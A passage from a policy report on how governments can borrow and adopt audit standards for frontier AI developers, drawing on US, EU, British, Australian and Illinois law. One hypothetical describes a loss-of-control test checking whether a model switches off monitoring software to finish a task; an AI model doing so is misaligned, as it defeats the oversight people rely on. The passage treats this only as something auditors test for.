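Incorporation by reference gives an outside document legal force by naming it in a law or rule instead of reprinting it. The reference usually specifies an edition. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) requires American federal agencies to do this, and limits the incorporation to the edition that the Director of the Federal Register has approved, excluding later revisions.

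The agency describes the document in the preamble to its proposed rule, and the Director of the Federal Register returns the proposal if the preamble falls short. The Director must then formally approve the incorporation; printing the rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, does not count as approval. The eCFR's *§ 51.9 What is the proper language of incorporation?* requires wording that is precise, complete and clear that the agency intends the incorporation. State agencies also use dated references. The Illinois General Assembly's *Section 20.1 Incorporation by Reference*, an agency rule, adopts federal and industry rules as they stood on a specified date and excludes later editions.

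With a dated reference, auditors would still have to make only one attempt in 2028 and each later year until the regulator amended its rule. The regulator keeps full control, and everybody knows which text applies. But each amendment normally needs a proposal, a comment period and a final rule, and a regulator with a small staff may not find time for one. Federal officials once found many references in the code to editions that publishers had since revised, although the agencies were already enforcing the newer ones. Where the two editions conflict, an auditor cannot follow both the rule as written and the rule as enforced.

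A dated reference therefore suits engagement standards better than dangerous-capability tests.

### Following the latest edition

A law can instead refer to a standard "as amended from time to time", so the publisher controls later changes. Auditors would then have to make ten attempts as soon as the new edition took effect, even if the government took no action.

The usual objection to automatically adopting a standard's later revisions is that it delegates lawmaking to an outside body. If the legislature considered a standard that required one attempt, people whom voters cannot remove could later change it to ten, and the developers who have to pay for the extra work may have no chance to comment. In the United States, the objection is also constitutional. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers, together with a majority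 of miners, set working hours for the whole industry. American courts have been more tolerant when a public agency has to approve the private body's proposals.

The objection is strongest when the outside body belongs to the companies under audit. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards authority, for example, and if a law referred to its standards "as amended", those companies could change their own legal duties. The objection is weaker for a body with broad membership and open consultation, since the legislature can always repeal the reference.

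Countries differ on whether regulations can automatically adopt later versions of an outside document. Canada's Statutory Instruments Act lets regulators refer to outside documents as amended. Australia's Legislation Act generally forbids this for documents that are not themselves legislation, unless the parent act allows it. As a compromise, each new edition could take effect after six months unless the regulator objects. The regulator would need someone able to read the new edition and spot any problems in that time.

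### Leaving the standard unnamed

Some laws, such as Illinois's, require work to meet "generally accepted" standards without naming a document. A similar phrase works well in American accounting because the Securities and Exchange Commission has formally recognised one board's accounting standards as generally accepted. Without such recognition, the profession determines which standards qualify, and in a dispute a court or regulator decides afterwards what was generally accepted at the time.

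This makes it unclear whether the 2028 revision's ten attempts would become obligatory when the publisher issues the new edition, when most auditors follow it, or only when a court decides that auditors should have followed it. A developer that prefers one attempt has an incentive to look for an auditor who still accepts one. In a field with very few auditors, the habits of two or three firms could also become the "generally accepted" standard without anyone having examined them.

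An advantage of the open phrase is that it can cover a good standard written after the law passed, without an amendment. A regulator could remove much of the uncertainty by publishing a list of the standards it considers generally accepted, although it might as well then name them in a rule.

### Presumption of conformity

EU law sets a general requirement, and a separate harmonised standard provides one accepted way to meet it. The European Commission asks the European standards organisations to draft the standard, checks what they deliver, and publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a product that conforms to the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

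The AI Act uses this method for general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 40*). The standard remains voluntary, so a developer can comply in another way, but it must then explain how it does so. The presumption is also rebuttable, so an authority can still show that a model that meets the standard breaks the law.

Articles 53 and 55 let developers of general-purpose models rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. The code does not give them the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would. A developer that uses neither has to show the Commission that its own method is adequate.

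Under the European Commission's *Article 41*, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself if the standards organisations refuse its request, miss the deadline, or deliver something that does not match the request or protects fundamental rights too weakly. It can do so only if no harmonised standard is in force or expected within a reasonable period. Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, and a developer that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. Once the Official Journal carries a reference to a harmonised standard on the same subject, the Commission must repeal the specifications that overlap with it. This power could matter in practice because the standards for high-risk systems are late. The EU has moved the duties they support to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital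 Omnibus on AI has been published*.

The standards organisation writes the new edition, but the Commission decides whether and when it has legal effect. In the example, the 2028 edition would have no legal effect until the Commission published a reference to it. The 2026 edition would normally keep its effect for a transition period. A developer that went on using the old edition after that period would lose the presumption but would not automatically be breaking the law.

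This method was built for checking products. It fits the criteria layer best and does less for the layers that concern the auditor. Article 32 gives a similar presumption to the bodies that certify high-risk systems, and Article 39 lets some bodies outside the EU do that work, but a general-purpose model does not need a certificate. A government that wanted to use the EU's method for audits would first have to require audits in its own law. It could then list the editions that count as an adequate way to do the audit, and update the list without going back to the legislature. This is probably the best of the four routes for tests that change every few months.

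### Identical, modified and not equivalent

A country can use any of the four routes for a standard it has modified. The common vocabulary for such changes comes from ISO/IEC's *Regional or national adoption of International Standards and other International Deliverables* (2005), known as Guide 21-1. Genorma's *ISO/IEC Guide 21-1:2005* lists the guide as confirmed in October 2023. ISO and IEC wrote the guide for standards bodies and expressly excluded adoption in technical regulations, but a legislature can use its categories.

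A national standard is identical to an international one if it has the same technical content, structure and wording. Small edits are allowed, such as correcting misprints, writing "elevators" for "lifts" or adding an annex of advice that changes no requirement. The test, which the guide calls the "vice versa principle", is that anything acceptable under either standard is also acceptable under the other.

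A country that modifies a standard must list and explain its technical changes and keep the structure close enough to the original for easy comparison. The national version can contain more or less than the original, alter a requirement, or offer an alternative to it. The vice versa principle, under which anything acceptable under one version is also acceptable under the other, no longer holds.

If the country does not clearly identify its changes, the guide classes the result as "not equivalent" and does not count it as an adoption. The same category applies when only a minority of the original provisions remain. A country could therefore keep 95% of the requirements and still fall into this category because it rewrote the text without listing its changes.

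A country can easily modify a standard by accident. For example, ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, relies on the general certification rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1. If a country adopted ISO/IEC 42006 word for word but replaced that reference with one to its own, different certification rules, its version would count as modified.

Guide 21-1 also covers how to publish the adopted text. A standards body can issue a short endorsement notice that gives the international standard national status, or it can reprint the text with any changes marked in boxes or by a line in the margin. The guide advises against redrafting, because new wording can hide a technical change. It recommends keeping changes visible so that people continue to ask whether they are still necessary, since a hidden change may remain long after the reason for it has gone. This advice is useful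 for frontier AI, where a country might relax a requirement only because it can't yet find enough qualified evaluators.

Guide 21-1 warns that if standards bodies in two countries each change the same standard in ways they consider insignificant, the changes may add up so that neither body can accept the other's version.

### What the international auditing board allows

A foreign regulator learns little from the label "modified", which covers both additions and deletions. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which issues ISAE 3000 and the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), treats the two differently. Its policy on national changes, available in French as the IAASB's *Modifications des Normes internationales du Conseil des normes internationales d'audit et d'assurance* (2006), sets conditions under which a country can change the board's standards and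 still claim that its own conform to them. The policy is non-authoritative, as IAS Plus' *IAASB guidance for national modifications to ISAs* (2006) points out, so it describes what the board will recognise but has no legal force.

A country can fairly easily add whatever its own law requires to the international text. It can also add other requirements or guidance that are consistent with that text. The board asks to be told about these other additions so that it can consider them for its own standards.

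A country can delete or amend parts of the international standard in only three situations. It can remove an option where the standard offers several. It can remove or change a requirement that its law does not permit or that must change to fit the law. It can also do so where the standard allows for differences in practice between countries. In the last two situations, the country must replace a deleted requirement with a suitable alternative that achieves the same objective. The board expects conflicts with national law to be infrequent.

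Under the policy, the board also does not approve of a country describing its standards in vague terms such as "based on" or "substantially in conformity with" the international ones. A country has to mark or explain its changes and adopt them after a transparent process that considers a wide range of views.

A government that borrows ISAE 3000 for AI audits must meet two further conditions to claim conformity with it. The people who use the standard must be subject to national rules that conform to the board's quality control standards, which apply to the audit firm as a whole. And if the country adopts ISAE 3000 without the other assurance standards in its series, it must disclose that when making the claim.

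AUASB (2022) describes Australia's auditing board as mostly a "standards-taker", which modifies an international standard only for a compelling reason. The standard must be inconsistent with Australian law or with practices that serve the Australian public interest. The board must also be satisfied that the benefits of a change outweigh its costs, mainly those of complying with a standard that differs from the international one. It marks its additions as Australian paragraphs and notes every deletion.

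The Australian text is weaker than the IAASB policy it implements on one point. The IAASB requires a replacement for a deleted requirement, but the AUASB undertakes only to consider whether a replacement could meet the objective. New Zealand has a similar policy, according to APESB (2026), the Australian board for accountants' ethics, and the two countries also try to keep their auditing standards consistent.

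### How Britain adds to the international standards

Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), has legal authority to set the technical standards for company audits, and an auditor who ignores them can lose the registration needed to do the work. The FRC takes most of the content from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). According to the FRC's *Scope and Authority of Audit and Assurance Pronouncements* (2023), it adds requirements and guidance for British conditions to the international text and marks the additions with grey shading. Because none of the British requirements conflicts with the international ones, an auditor who follows the British version can also claim compliance with the international standards.

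The FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 700 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), which covers the auditor's report, has several additions of this kind. Many have hyphenated numbers so that the international paragraphs can keep their original numbers. Paragraph 20 requires the report to be in writing, and the British paragraph 20-1 adds that its language must be clear and unambiguous. For audits of "public interest entities", such as listed companies, paragraph 45-1 requires the auditor to state who appointed the firm and how long it has served without a break, and to declare that it did not provide any prohibited services.

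One British change removes an option, although it looks like an addition. The international text lets the auditor write either that the accounts "present fairly" the company's position or that they give "a true and fair view" of it, and treats the two phrases as equivalent. British auditors must use the second. This fits the IAASB's policy, because a report with the British wording also satisfies the international standard.

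Another addition worth copying for AI is the rule that a British auditor cannot conclude that accounts give a true and fair view solely because the company followed the accounting standards and the law. A similar rule would prevent an auditor from calling a frontier developer's hacking test adequate solely because the developer had followed its own written procedure. The developer from the previous section, whose test counted a model's refusal to hack as inability to do so, would then find it harder to get a clean report.

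The auditor of a British company's foreign subsidiary does not have to follow the British additions, although the auditor of the whole group may ask for them. An AI law could likewise accept local work done to the international standard at a developer's foreign laboratory.

An adapted standard needs continuous upkeep. When the FRC revised several of its standards, it had to amend others across the British set to match (FRC, 2025). But a country that adapts standards can also act before the international board, the IAASB, does. According to The Accountant's *FRC issues final UK audit standard revisions on fraud and going concern*, Britain strengthened its rules on fraud and on companies at risk of failing before the IAASB did. The FRC then aligned them with the new international text and expected only limited extra work for auditors, because many of the stronger provisions were already in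 use.

### Adding a test or deleting a record

Suppose an international standard for frontier AI audits requires the auditor to test a model's ability to hack and to help with biological weapons. For every test run, the auditor must record the model version, the tools, the settings and the result. Country B adopts the standard unchanged.

Suppose country A adopts the standard that country B uses, with one addition, a duty to test for loss of control. The auditor might, for instance, check whether the model tries to switch off monitoring software when that would help it finish a task. An auditor in A then does everything B requires plus the extra test, so B's regulator can ignore that test and use the rest of the report. This is easier if the extra test has its own section, much as British auditors normally report on additional legal duties separately from their opinion on the accounts.

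An addition can still cause trouble if it contradicts the standard. If A's loss-of-control test needs a live internet connection and the standard forbids one during any test, the auditor cannot comply with both. A would also create a problem if it wanted a single verdict on the whole model. A bad result on loss of control would make the verdict negative, and B could not tell from it whether the model had passed the two tests B requires.

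Now suppose that A adopts the standard without the extra test and deletes the duty to record each run, because its security service fears that thieves could learn from records of successful attacks. The auditor runs the model on the 40 hacking exercises and reports that it solved three. Even if the testing was excellent, B's regulator cannot find out whether the safety filters were on, whether the auditor tested the version that customers use, or whether the report omits some runs.

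The audit might still be usable. If A has only stopped requiring the records, the auditor can keep them voluntarily and so comply with the original standard. If A has banned them, A needs a substitute that achieves the same objective. For example, it could have the auditor keep sealed records in a secure room, where B's inspectors can read but not copy them.

The table applies Guide 21-1 and, by analogy, the IAASB's policy to these changes. It assumes that A lists and explains each one.

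| Change made by country A | Category in Guide 21-1 | Conformity under the IAASB's approach | Can country B use the audit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a loss-of-control test | Modified | Kept | Yes |
| Adds a test that breaks one of the standard's own rules | Modified | Lost | Only the parts that the conflict does not affect |
| Deletes the duty to keep records, by choice | Modified | Lost | Only if the auditor kept them anyway |
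| Bans ordinary records by law and requires sealed ones | Modified | Kept, if the sealed records achieve the same objective | Probably, if B's inspectors can read them |

Guide 21-1 puts all four changes in the same category, so B's regulator has to check whether each one adds to the standard or deletes from it. A report that meets the modified standard will normally also meet the original if the changes are additions, but may not if anything was deleted.

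Even harmless additions to a standard can create extra work. If five countries each add a different test, an audit that meets the international standard and one country's rules still won't meet the rules of the other four. A developer that wants one audit for all five would have to commission every extra test. Australia's requirement that the benefits of a change outweigh the compliance costs would therefore make sense for AI audits too, since so few people can do the testing.

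### Public access to standards that have legal force

Readers need access to a standard to check an audit against it. The accounting bodies make this fairly easy, and the FRC and AUASB publish their standards online for free. ISO and its national members sell theirs and hold the copyright. An endorsement notice only refers to the international text, so readers still have to buy that text.

The leading European case began in 2018, when two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect commercial interests, including copyright. The EU's General Court upheld the refusal, but in March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned it. The Court of Justice reasoned that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects. It found an overriding public interest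 in disclosure because people may need to read the standards to find out whether a product complies with the law.

The judgment is narrower than some descriptions suggest. It concerned a request for documents that the Commission held, and it did not abolish copyright in standards or require the standards bodies to put everything online. It also concerned harmonised standards, which have a special legal effect, not every document that a law mentions.

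The dispute continued in late 2024, when ISO and IEC took the Commission to the General Court over public access to harmonised standards that contain their material. Sales of standards help ISO and IEC pay for drafting them. If adoption in Europe means free access, they may become less willing to let European bodies reuse their texts, which would make identical adoption harder.

American law has moved in a similar direction. In 2023 a federal appeals court held that Public.Resource.Org's non-commercial posting of standards incorporated by reference into law was fair use. Canadian legislation requires regulators to ensure that any document they incorporate is accessible, and nobody can be punished for breaking a rule in a document that was not accessible to them.

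For AI audits, a government would do best to arrange free public access to a standard before adopting it. It could buy a licence that lets anyone read the text online, or choose a text that is already free, such as the NIST framework. Large developers can easily afford to buy a standard, so free access matters most to journalists, researchers and members of the public who want to know what a clean audit report means.

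### What trade law asks

Guide 21-1 gives another reason to adopt international standards, which is that they help remove technical barriers to trade, as the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade acknowledges. Under Article 2.4, when a member country makes technical regulations for products and a relevant international standard exists, it must use the standard as a basis unless doing so would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as protecting health or national security. A regulation that pursues such an aim and follows the international standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. Article 5.4 has a similar rule for the procedures that countries use to check whether products comply.

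A regulation can use a standard "as a basis" without copying it, but it cannot contradict the standard. In 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against a European regulation that allowed only one species of fish to be sold as sardines. The regulation contradicted the international standard, which allowed other species to be sold as sardines under a qualified name, such as one that included the country of origin.

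It is doubtful that any of this applies to audits of frontier AI developers. The agreement covers products, not services. A robot with a built-in model is a product, but a model that customers use over the internet looks more like a service, and an audit is certainly one. The agreement also concerns the characteristics of products and how companies make them. A rule about a developer's test procedures might fit that description, but a rule about its whistleblowers or its board would be much harder to fit. The EU notified its draft AI Act to the WTO under the agreement in 2021, but that act also covers AI in machinery and other physical products, so the notification does not settle the question for frontier models.

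Services are covered by a separate agreement, the General Agreement on Trade in Services, which has a weaker rule. When other members judge whether a country has kept certain of its commitments on services, they must take account of the international standards the country applies, but the rule does not require the country to use them.

Even if the agreement on technical barriers applied, a country would still have to identify a relevant international standard. The agreement defines an international body as one whose membership is open to the relevant bodies of all WTO members. ISO meets that definition, but an association of American AI companies would not. ISO/IEC 42001 is therefore the obvious candidate, but a government could reasonably argue that a management standard is ineffective for finding out whether a model can carry out cyberattacks.

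## Starting on time with borrowed standards

Whichever legal route a government takes, it has to settle the standard well before the first audit. Until it does, an audit firm cannot easily hire the right people, teach them a method or agree a price with the developer.

A firm that starts hiring late can pay more to catch up, but nobody can recreate deleted records. If a developer deletes its network logs after 90 days, and a standard published in December requires a sample from the whole year, about three-quarters of the year's logs will already be gone. The auditor could not then give a clean report, even if the developer had kept every hacking test isolated.

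A government can save time by borrowing a standard even if it doubts whether the standard will suit its needs in the long run. It can adopt the text as an interim standard, which stays in force until the government replaces or confirms it.

### How the American audit regulator began

After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Until then, the accounting profession had written its own auditing standards through the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The act gave the new board, supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the power to set standards for audits of listed companies.

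The board had authority over the standards before it had written any. Companies still had to file audited accounts, and the SEC's staff accepted an audit report only if it stated that the auditor had followed generally accepted auditing standards. Without a decision on which standards now counted, auditors would not have known which ones they were claiming to have followed.

Congress had foreseen the problem. The SEC's order in the Federal Register (2003) explains that the act let the board adopt "any portion" of the standards that professional groups of accountants had proposed. The board had to find that the standards met the act's requirements and were needed as initial or transitional standards. The SEC could approve them without the procedure that applied to the board's other rules.

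This shortcut was available only until the SEC formally found the board ready to operate, which it expected to do around 26 April 2003. The AICPA was still working on some drafts that March. The SEC's acting chief accountant warned in a letter (SEC, 2003) that these drafts would miss the date and would not become part of the transitional standards. After the SEC made its finding, any new standard would have to go through full rulemaking.

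The board adopted the profession's standards as they existed on 16 April 2003, and the SEC approved them nine days later. Five rules contained the standards, each with a "T" for "temporary" in its number.

| Rule of 2003 | What the board took over | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3200T, auditing | The AICPA's generally accepted auditing standards | The board has replaced many of them in stages; others survive under new numbers |
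| 3300T, attestation | The AICPA's attestation standards, for work connected with company audits | Partly still in use |
| 3400T, quality control | The AICPA's quality control standards and some membership rules for firms with listed clients | Ends on 15 December 2026 |
| 3500T, ethics | The AICPA's rule on integrity and objectivity | A new standard replaces that rule on 15 December 2026 |
| 3600T, independence | The AICPA's independence rule and the standards of a separate Independence Standards Board | Now part of Rule 3500T, which remains "interim" |

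In its release, reprinted in AICPA (2004), the board gave "continuity and certainty" as its reason for borrowing the standards. It read the texts closely enough to leave out what did not fit, including the duties to join the AICPA, pay dues to it and undergo its peer reviews. Small firms had been able to ask an AICPA committee for relief from the rule that a second partner must review each audit. The board deleted that clause and let firms apply to the board itself. Where the borrowed independence rules differed from the SEC's own, auditors had to follow the stricter one.

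The standards also took effect before the licensing system. Audit firms had 180 days to register with the board, but the board applied the interim standards to them from the start, as if they had already registered. A government that borrows engagement standards for AI audits could likewise apply them before its register of auditors is complete.

One omission was public access to the standards, which the AICPA owned. The board could put them on its website only after the AICPA consented, as the PCAOB's *Board to Publish Interim Standards on Web Site* announced in September 2004. For the 17 months before that, auditors of every American listed company had to follow standards that the regulator had not published.

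### Temporary rules that lasted 23 years

In the PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of Interim Auditing Standards*, a board member said the standards were "in a sense" written in "disappearing ink". He explained that the board could not have made informed judgments about them in its first three and a half months. The board would review each one later and then confirm, change or repeal it.

The review was slow. The board wrote its own standards on some subjects within a year or two, but it did not replace the inherited standards on the auditor's basic responsibilities until 2024, when the SEC's *Order Granting Approval of Auditing Standard 1000* approved a single new text. The quality control rules have lasted even longer. According to Mondo Visione's *SEC Approves A New PCAOB Quality Control Standard*, the AICPA had developed them almost 30 years earlier, before the frauds that led to the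 board's creation. The board left them in force for more than 23 years, even though Congress had created it because audits had failed.

The board adopted their replacement, QC 1000, in May 2024, with a start date of 15 December 2025. Some firms ran into problems that the board thought they might not be able to solve in time, so it postponed the start by a year (PCAOB, 2025). Meanwhile, 13 borrowed quality control texts stayed in force, including a sample statement of a firm's philosophy.

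In September 2026 the board also trimmed the new standard, partly to bring it closer to other quality management standards. Among other changes, the largest firms no longer need an outsider to give an independent view of their quality control, and firms must keep the related records for five years instead of seven (PCAOB, 2026). The SEC approved the changes on 2 November (Vien, *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*), and the start date remains 15 December 2026. The board may borrow more. This year it asked the public about aligning its auditing standards with the international ones (Mondaq, *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities*, 2026).

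The precedent supports borrowing as a way to start on time. The board had standards in force within months of opening, and audits continued without a break. But the SEC's order had no end date, so the standards would apply until somebody changed them. The board promised a schedule for its review, but a late review had no legal consequence. The board probably had more urgent work every year, and audit firms had already built their procedures around the old texts.

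Some of the standards probably lasted because they worked, so their age alone does not prove neglect. But one gap lasted too. The AICPA had a section for firms with listed clients, and the board applied that section's membership rules only to firms that already belonged to it, saying it might extend them to others later. One of these rules requires an auditor to notify the SEC when it resigns or a client dismisses it. The package that takes effect with QC 1000 finally extends this duty to every registered firm.

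### What waiting cost the European Union

The EU set the start dates for its AI Act duties before the supporting standards were written, and expected the standards to be ready in time. In 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards organisations to produce standards by April 2025 for the Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The organisations missed that deadline. Most of the duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices were due to start a year later.

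In July 2026, with the standards still unfinished, the EU's amending law postponed the two dates by 16 and 12 months, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. During the delay, people who apply for a job or a loan go without protections that the legislature had already granted them. Companies that prepared for the original date spent money earlier than competitors who bet on a postponement, so the next deadline will be less believable.

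The missing standards were only one reason. Companies had also lobbied for lighter rules, and several national authorities were not ready. The EU could not simply have borrowed ISO/IEC 42001, because that standard is mainly about how an organisation manages risks to its own objectives, while the AI Act protects the health, safety and rights of other people. The drafters therefore had to write a different quality management standard for the act.

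The EU's rules for general-purpose models did start on schedule, in August 2025, with the help of a stopgap code of practice. Independent experts drafted the code in less than a year, with contributions from companies, researchers and civil society groups. It was also late, coming out only three weeks before the duties began. But the Commission could not fine developers until August 2026, so they had a year to learn the rules at low risk. A government with an untested audit standard could likewise require audits a year before it punishes honest mistakes in them.

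### What the Illinois act requires

Illinois has also set a start date without a standard. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, as WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) reports.

The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty begins a year later. The duty applies to "large" frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A developer that first reaches that size in late 2027 or afterwards has 90 days before the duty applies.

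The text that the Illinois General Assembly enacted requires a developer to "annually retain" an auditor from January 2028, but it doesn't set a deadline for finishing the audit or specify the period the audit must cover. The developer must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it, so a slow audit delays publication. A developer could perhaps hire its first auditor in December 2028 and not publish the report until well into 2029. The duty to have and follow a safety framework also begins on 1 January 2028, so an auditor who starts that month will have very little compliance to examine.

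The audit clause refers only to the requirements "of this Section", meaning the section on safety frameworks, transparency reports and related disclosures. The duties to report serious incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections. An auditor would still look at incidents to some extent, because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to them. Some summaries suggest a broader scope, such as Skadden's, which describes an audit of compliance with "the Act's obligations".

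The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring specialists, and it needs no licence. A new firm of specialists might find it harder to qualify, because it has no record as an employer.

The act bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars payment that depends on the audit's result. It sets no waiting period for people who move from a developer to its auditor, doesn't limit how many years the same auditor can serve and doesn't expressly ban the auditor from also selling advice to the developer.

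Besides its finding on compliance, the auditor's report must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people in charge have real authority. It must also describe the method, the kinds of information the auditor reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive a redacted copy. The act gives them no right to demand unredacted reports or auditors' working papers. The legislature evidently thought they might obtain some, because the act exempts these documents from freedom of information requests if they "come into the possession" of either office.

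The requirement to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" may conflict with the developer's right under the act to limit what auditors record. Auditing and attestation standards normally require auditors to keep files from which an experienced colleague could understand the work. The act gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary, but lets the developer restrict copying, note-taking and the removal of documents to protect trade secrets or security. An auditor who leaves without notes cannot keep a proper file. The auditor and developer could arrange to keep a sealed file at the developer's premises, but they would need to agree on this before the work starts.

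The act also lets federal standards replace its own. The state agency must designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that meet four conditions. Three concern incident reporting and catastrophic risk, and the fourth is that the text requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the Illinois ones. A developer that declares it will follow a designated text counts as complying with the Illinois act to the extent that it follows that text, and violates the act if it breaches the text.

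No federal text seems to qualify yet. The voluntary White House accord is too vague for an official to call it equivalent. The clause covers only federal texts, so an audit under the law of New York, California or another country does not count under it. If Congress passed an audit law late in 2027, developers might have to choose between two sets of rules just as the first audits began.

### Whether a mandate can create a profession

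Opponents of the Illinois law argued that there were no standards for the audits it required. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, called the audit provisions "all liability and no standards", according to Gadget Review's *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*. The blog Anintent reports that NetChoice, another trade group, testified that compliance would be impossible because there were no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods for such audits.

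The complaint about liability has some merit. A developer that fails to get a proper audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations, while the act sets no penalty for an auditor who does poor work. The developer therefore bears the risk that a court will disagree with the auditor about what "generally accepted" meant.

However, "impossible" is an overstatement. The report does not need a pass mark, and a competent team can compare a developer's framework with the act, and the developer's conduct with that framework, even if the methods are immature. The penalties are also small for a company with revenue above $500 million. OpenAI and Anthropic, which would have to buy these audits, supported the bill.

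Supporters of a mandate reply that firms will not invest in auditing methods until somebody has to pay for them. Gadget Review expects the 2028 date to give auditing firms time to develop theirs. An earlier episode in American accounting is a closer parallel than the PCAOB. In 1941 the SEC began requiring auditors to state that they had followed generally accepted auditing standards, but the profession did not formally approve a set of such standards until 1948. There too, the legal phrase came before the profession had worked out its meaning. The Illinois act could encourage a similar process, because each published report must describe its method and the next auditor can copy or criticise it, though heavy redaction would slow this down.

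The parallel is imperfect because the United States already had thousands of practising accountants in 1941, whereas frontier AI has few auditors and few clients. If the act covered six developers and each paid $1 million a year, roughly what Brundage and colleagues estimate for an audit at the second of their four assurance levels, the $6 million total might employ a few dozen specialists. A mandate in one state can probably start a profession but is unlikely to support a large one unless other governments create demand for the same skills.

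### Counting back from January 2028

If Illinois wants useful audits to start in January 2028, each layer of the standards has its own deadline. The dates in the table are based on rough estimates of lead times: a year to recruit and train specialists, nine months for developers to set up their records, six months for auditors to prepare and test procedures, and three months to negotiate a contract.

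| Latest date | What has to be settled | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Auditor requirements: skills and independence | Firms recruit and train; anyone who needs a year's gap after working for a developer leaves by now |
| April 2027 | Criteria: what an adequate framework and adequate tests must contain | Developers write their frameworks and start keeping the right records |
| July 2027 | Engagement standards: evidence, materiality and form of report | Auditors write procedures, set prices and carry out a trial audit |
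| October 2027 | Terms of access, note-taking and storage of files | Developers and auditors sign contracts |
| December 2027 | Auditor oversight: which files auditors must keep and who can inspect them | The first audits begin |

The inspectors could start work in mid-2028, when the first reports might arrive. But the auditors need to know from the first day what the inspectors will want to see.

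These lead times may be optimistic, judging by the rollout of QC 1000. Experienced accounting firms had 19 months to prepare for it and some still weren't ready, so the board extended that to 31. Illinois allowed just under 18 months between the governor's signature and the start of the audit duty. An AI audit firm doesn't have old systems to rebuild, which may save time, but it has to develop methods that accountants already had.

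Borrowing helps most with the July date. An accountant who already works under the American attestation standards would need to learn about AI but not about evidence and reporting. Borrowing helps less with the January date, because a government can quickly adopt a list of required skills but may still lack people who have them. The act settles part of that first layer, such as the ban on financial interests, but doesn't define "demonstrated competence".

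Several Illinois authorities could supply the missing engagement standard. The legislature could name one, preferably in its spring session, because a bill passed after 31 May needs a three-fifths majority to take effect before the following June. The agency that administers the act could publish advice, although the act does not expressly let it choose auditing standards. The attorney general could act fastest, by publicly stating which standards the office would accept. Only that office can sue for the act's penalties, so the statement would remove much of the developers' uncertainty, although it would not bind a court.

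### Keeping interim standards temporary

An expiry date gives the regulator a reason to act, because the rule lapses if it does nothing. Illinois already has an example. The public act that contains the AI law also reprints a list of freedom of information exemptions, and the one for licence plate data expires on 1 July 2028. In Australia, most regulations lapse after about ten years unless the government remakes them.

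A simple expiry date is risky for an audit standard. If the standard lapses before a replacement is ready, developers must still get an audit, but auditors again have no agreed way to do it. Letting the regulator extend the standard one year at a time would be safer, provided that it publishes its reasons and a new date. The PCAOB's postponement of QC 1000 shows that an extension can be sensible. Having to defend every extension in public will make it harder for the regulator to grant 23 of them.

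A scheduled review works best when the law specifies who must carry it out, what they must examine and what decision they must reach. The Illinois agency must report every year from 1 January 2029 and may recommend changes to the act. This is useful, but the agency has no duty to examine whether the auditing standards work, and its first report could be due before anybody has finished an audit. A better time for the first review would be three months after the first full set of audit reports, when reviewers could compare how different auditors handled the same duty. The tests for dangerous capabilities need review at least twice a year, while a rule on the report's format could wait three years.

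The regulator can also name the gaps in a standard when borrowing it. A rule that borrows the attestation standards for AI could state that they do not specify how many attempts a hacking test needs or when an auditor may rely on the developer's own results. Auditors would then have to explain in each report how they handled both questions, so readers would not mistake a general accounting standard for a tested AI method. The PCAOB named one of its gaps when it limited some of its quality control rules to existing AICPA members, and that gap stayed open for more than two decades. Each gap the regulator names therefore needs a deadline and an official responsible for closing it.

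## Making one audit count in several jurisdictions

Suppose countries A and B have adopted the same audit standard word for word. An auditor in A finds that a frontier model has little hacking ability and signs a clean report, which the developer sends to B's regulator. The regulator knows which rules the auditor was supposed to follow, but not whether the auditor followed them or whether anyone in A would have noticed if it had not.

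B must therefore trust the auditor and the auditor's supervisor as well as the standard. The auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York already had to follow American auditing standards, but in 2020 the United States threatened to expel more than 200 of those companies from its stock exchanges because its inspectors could not check the auditors' files.

### Six forms of recognition

The weakest form of recognition is reuse of evidence. B still requires its own audit, but B's auditor can use the test logs and interview notes from the audit in A. This takes little trust, because the auditor can repeat a few of the tests and see whether the results match.

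With one-sided acceptance, one jurisdiction accepts another's audit reports and asks for nothing in return. Malaysia's Medical Device Authority, for example, decided in September 2025 to accept reports from an audit programme that five other countries run. A small country can do this quickly and stop whenever it likes, but it has no say in how the auditors work.

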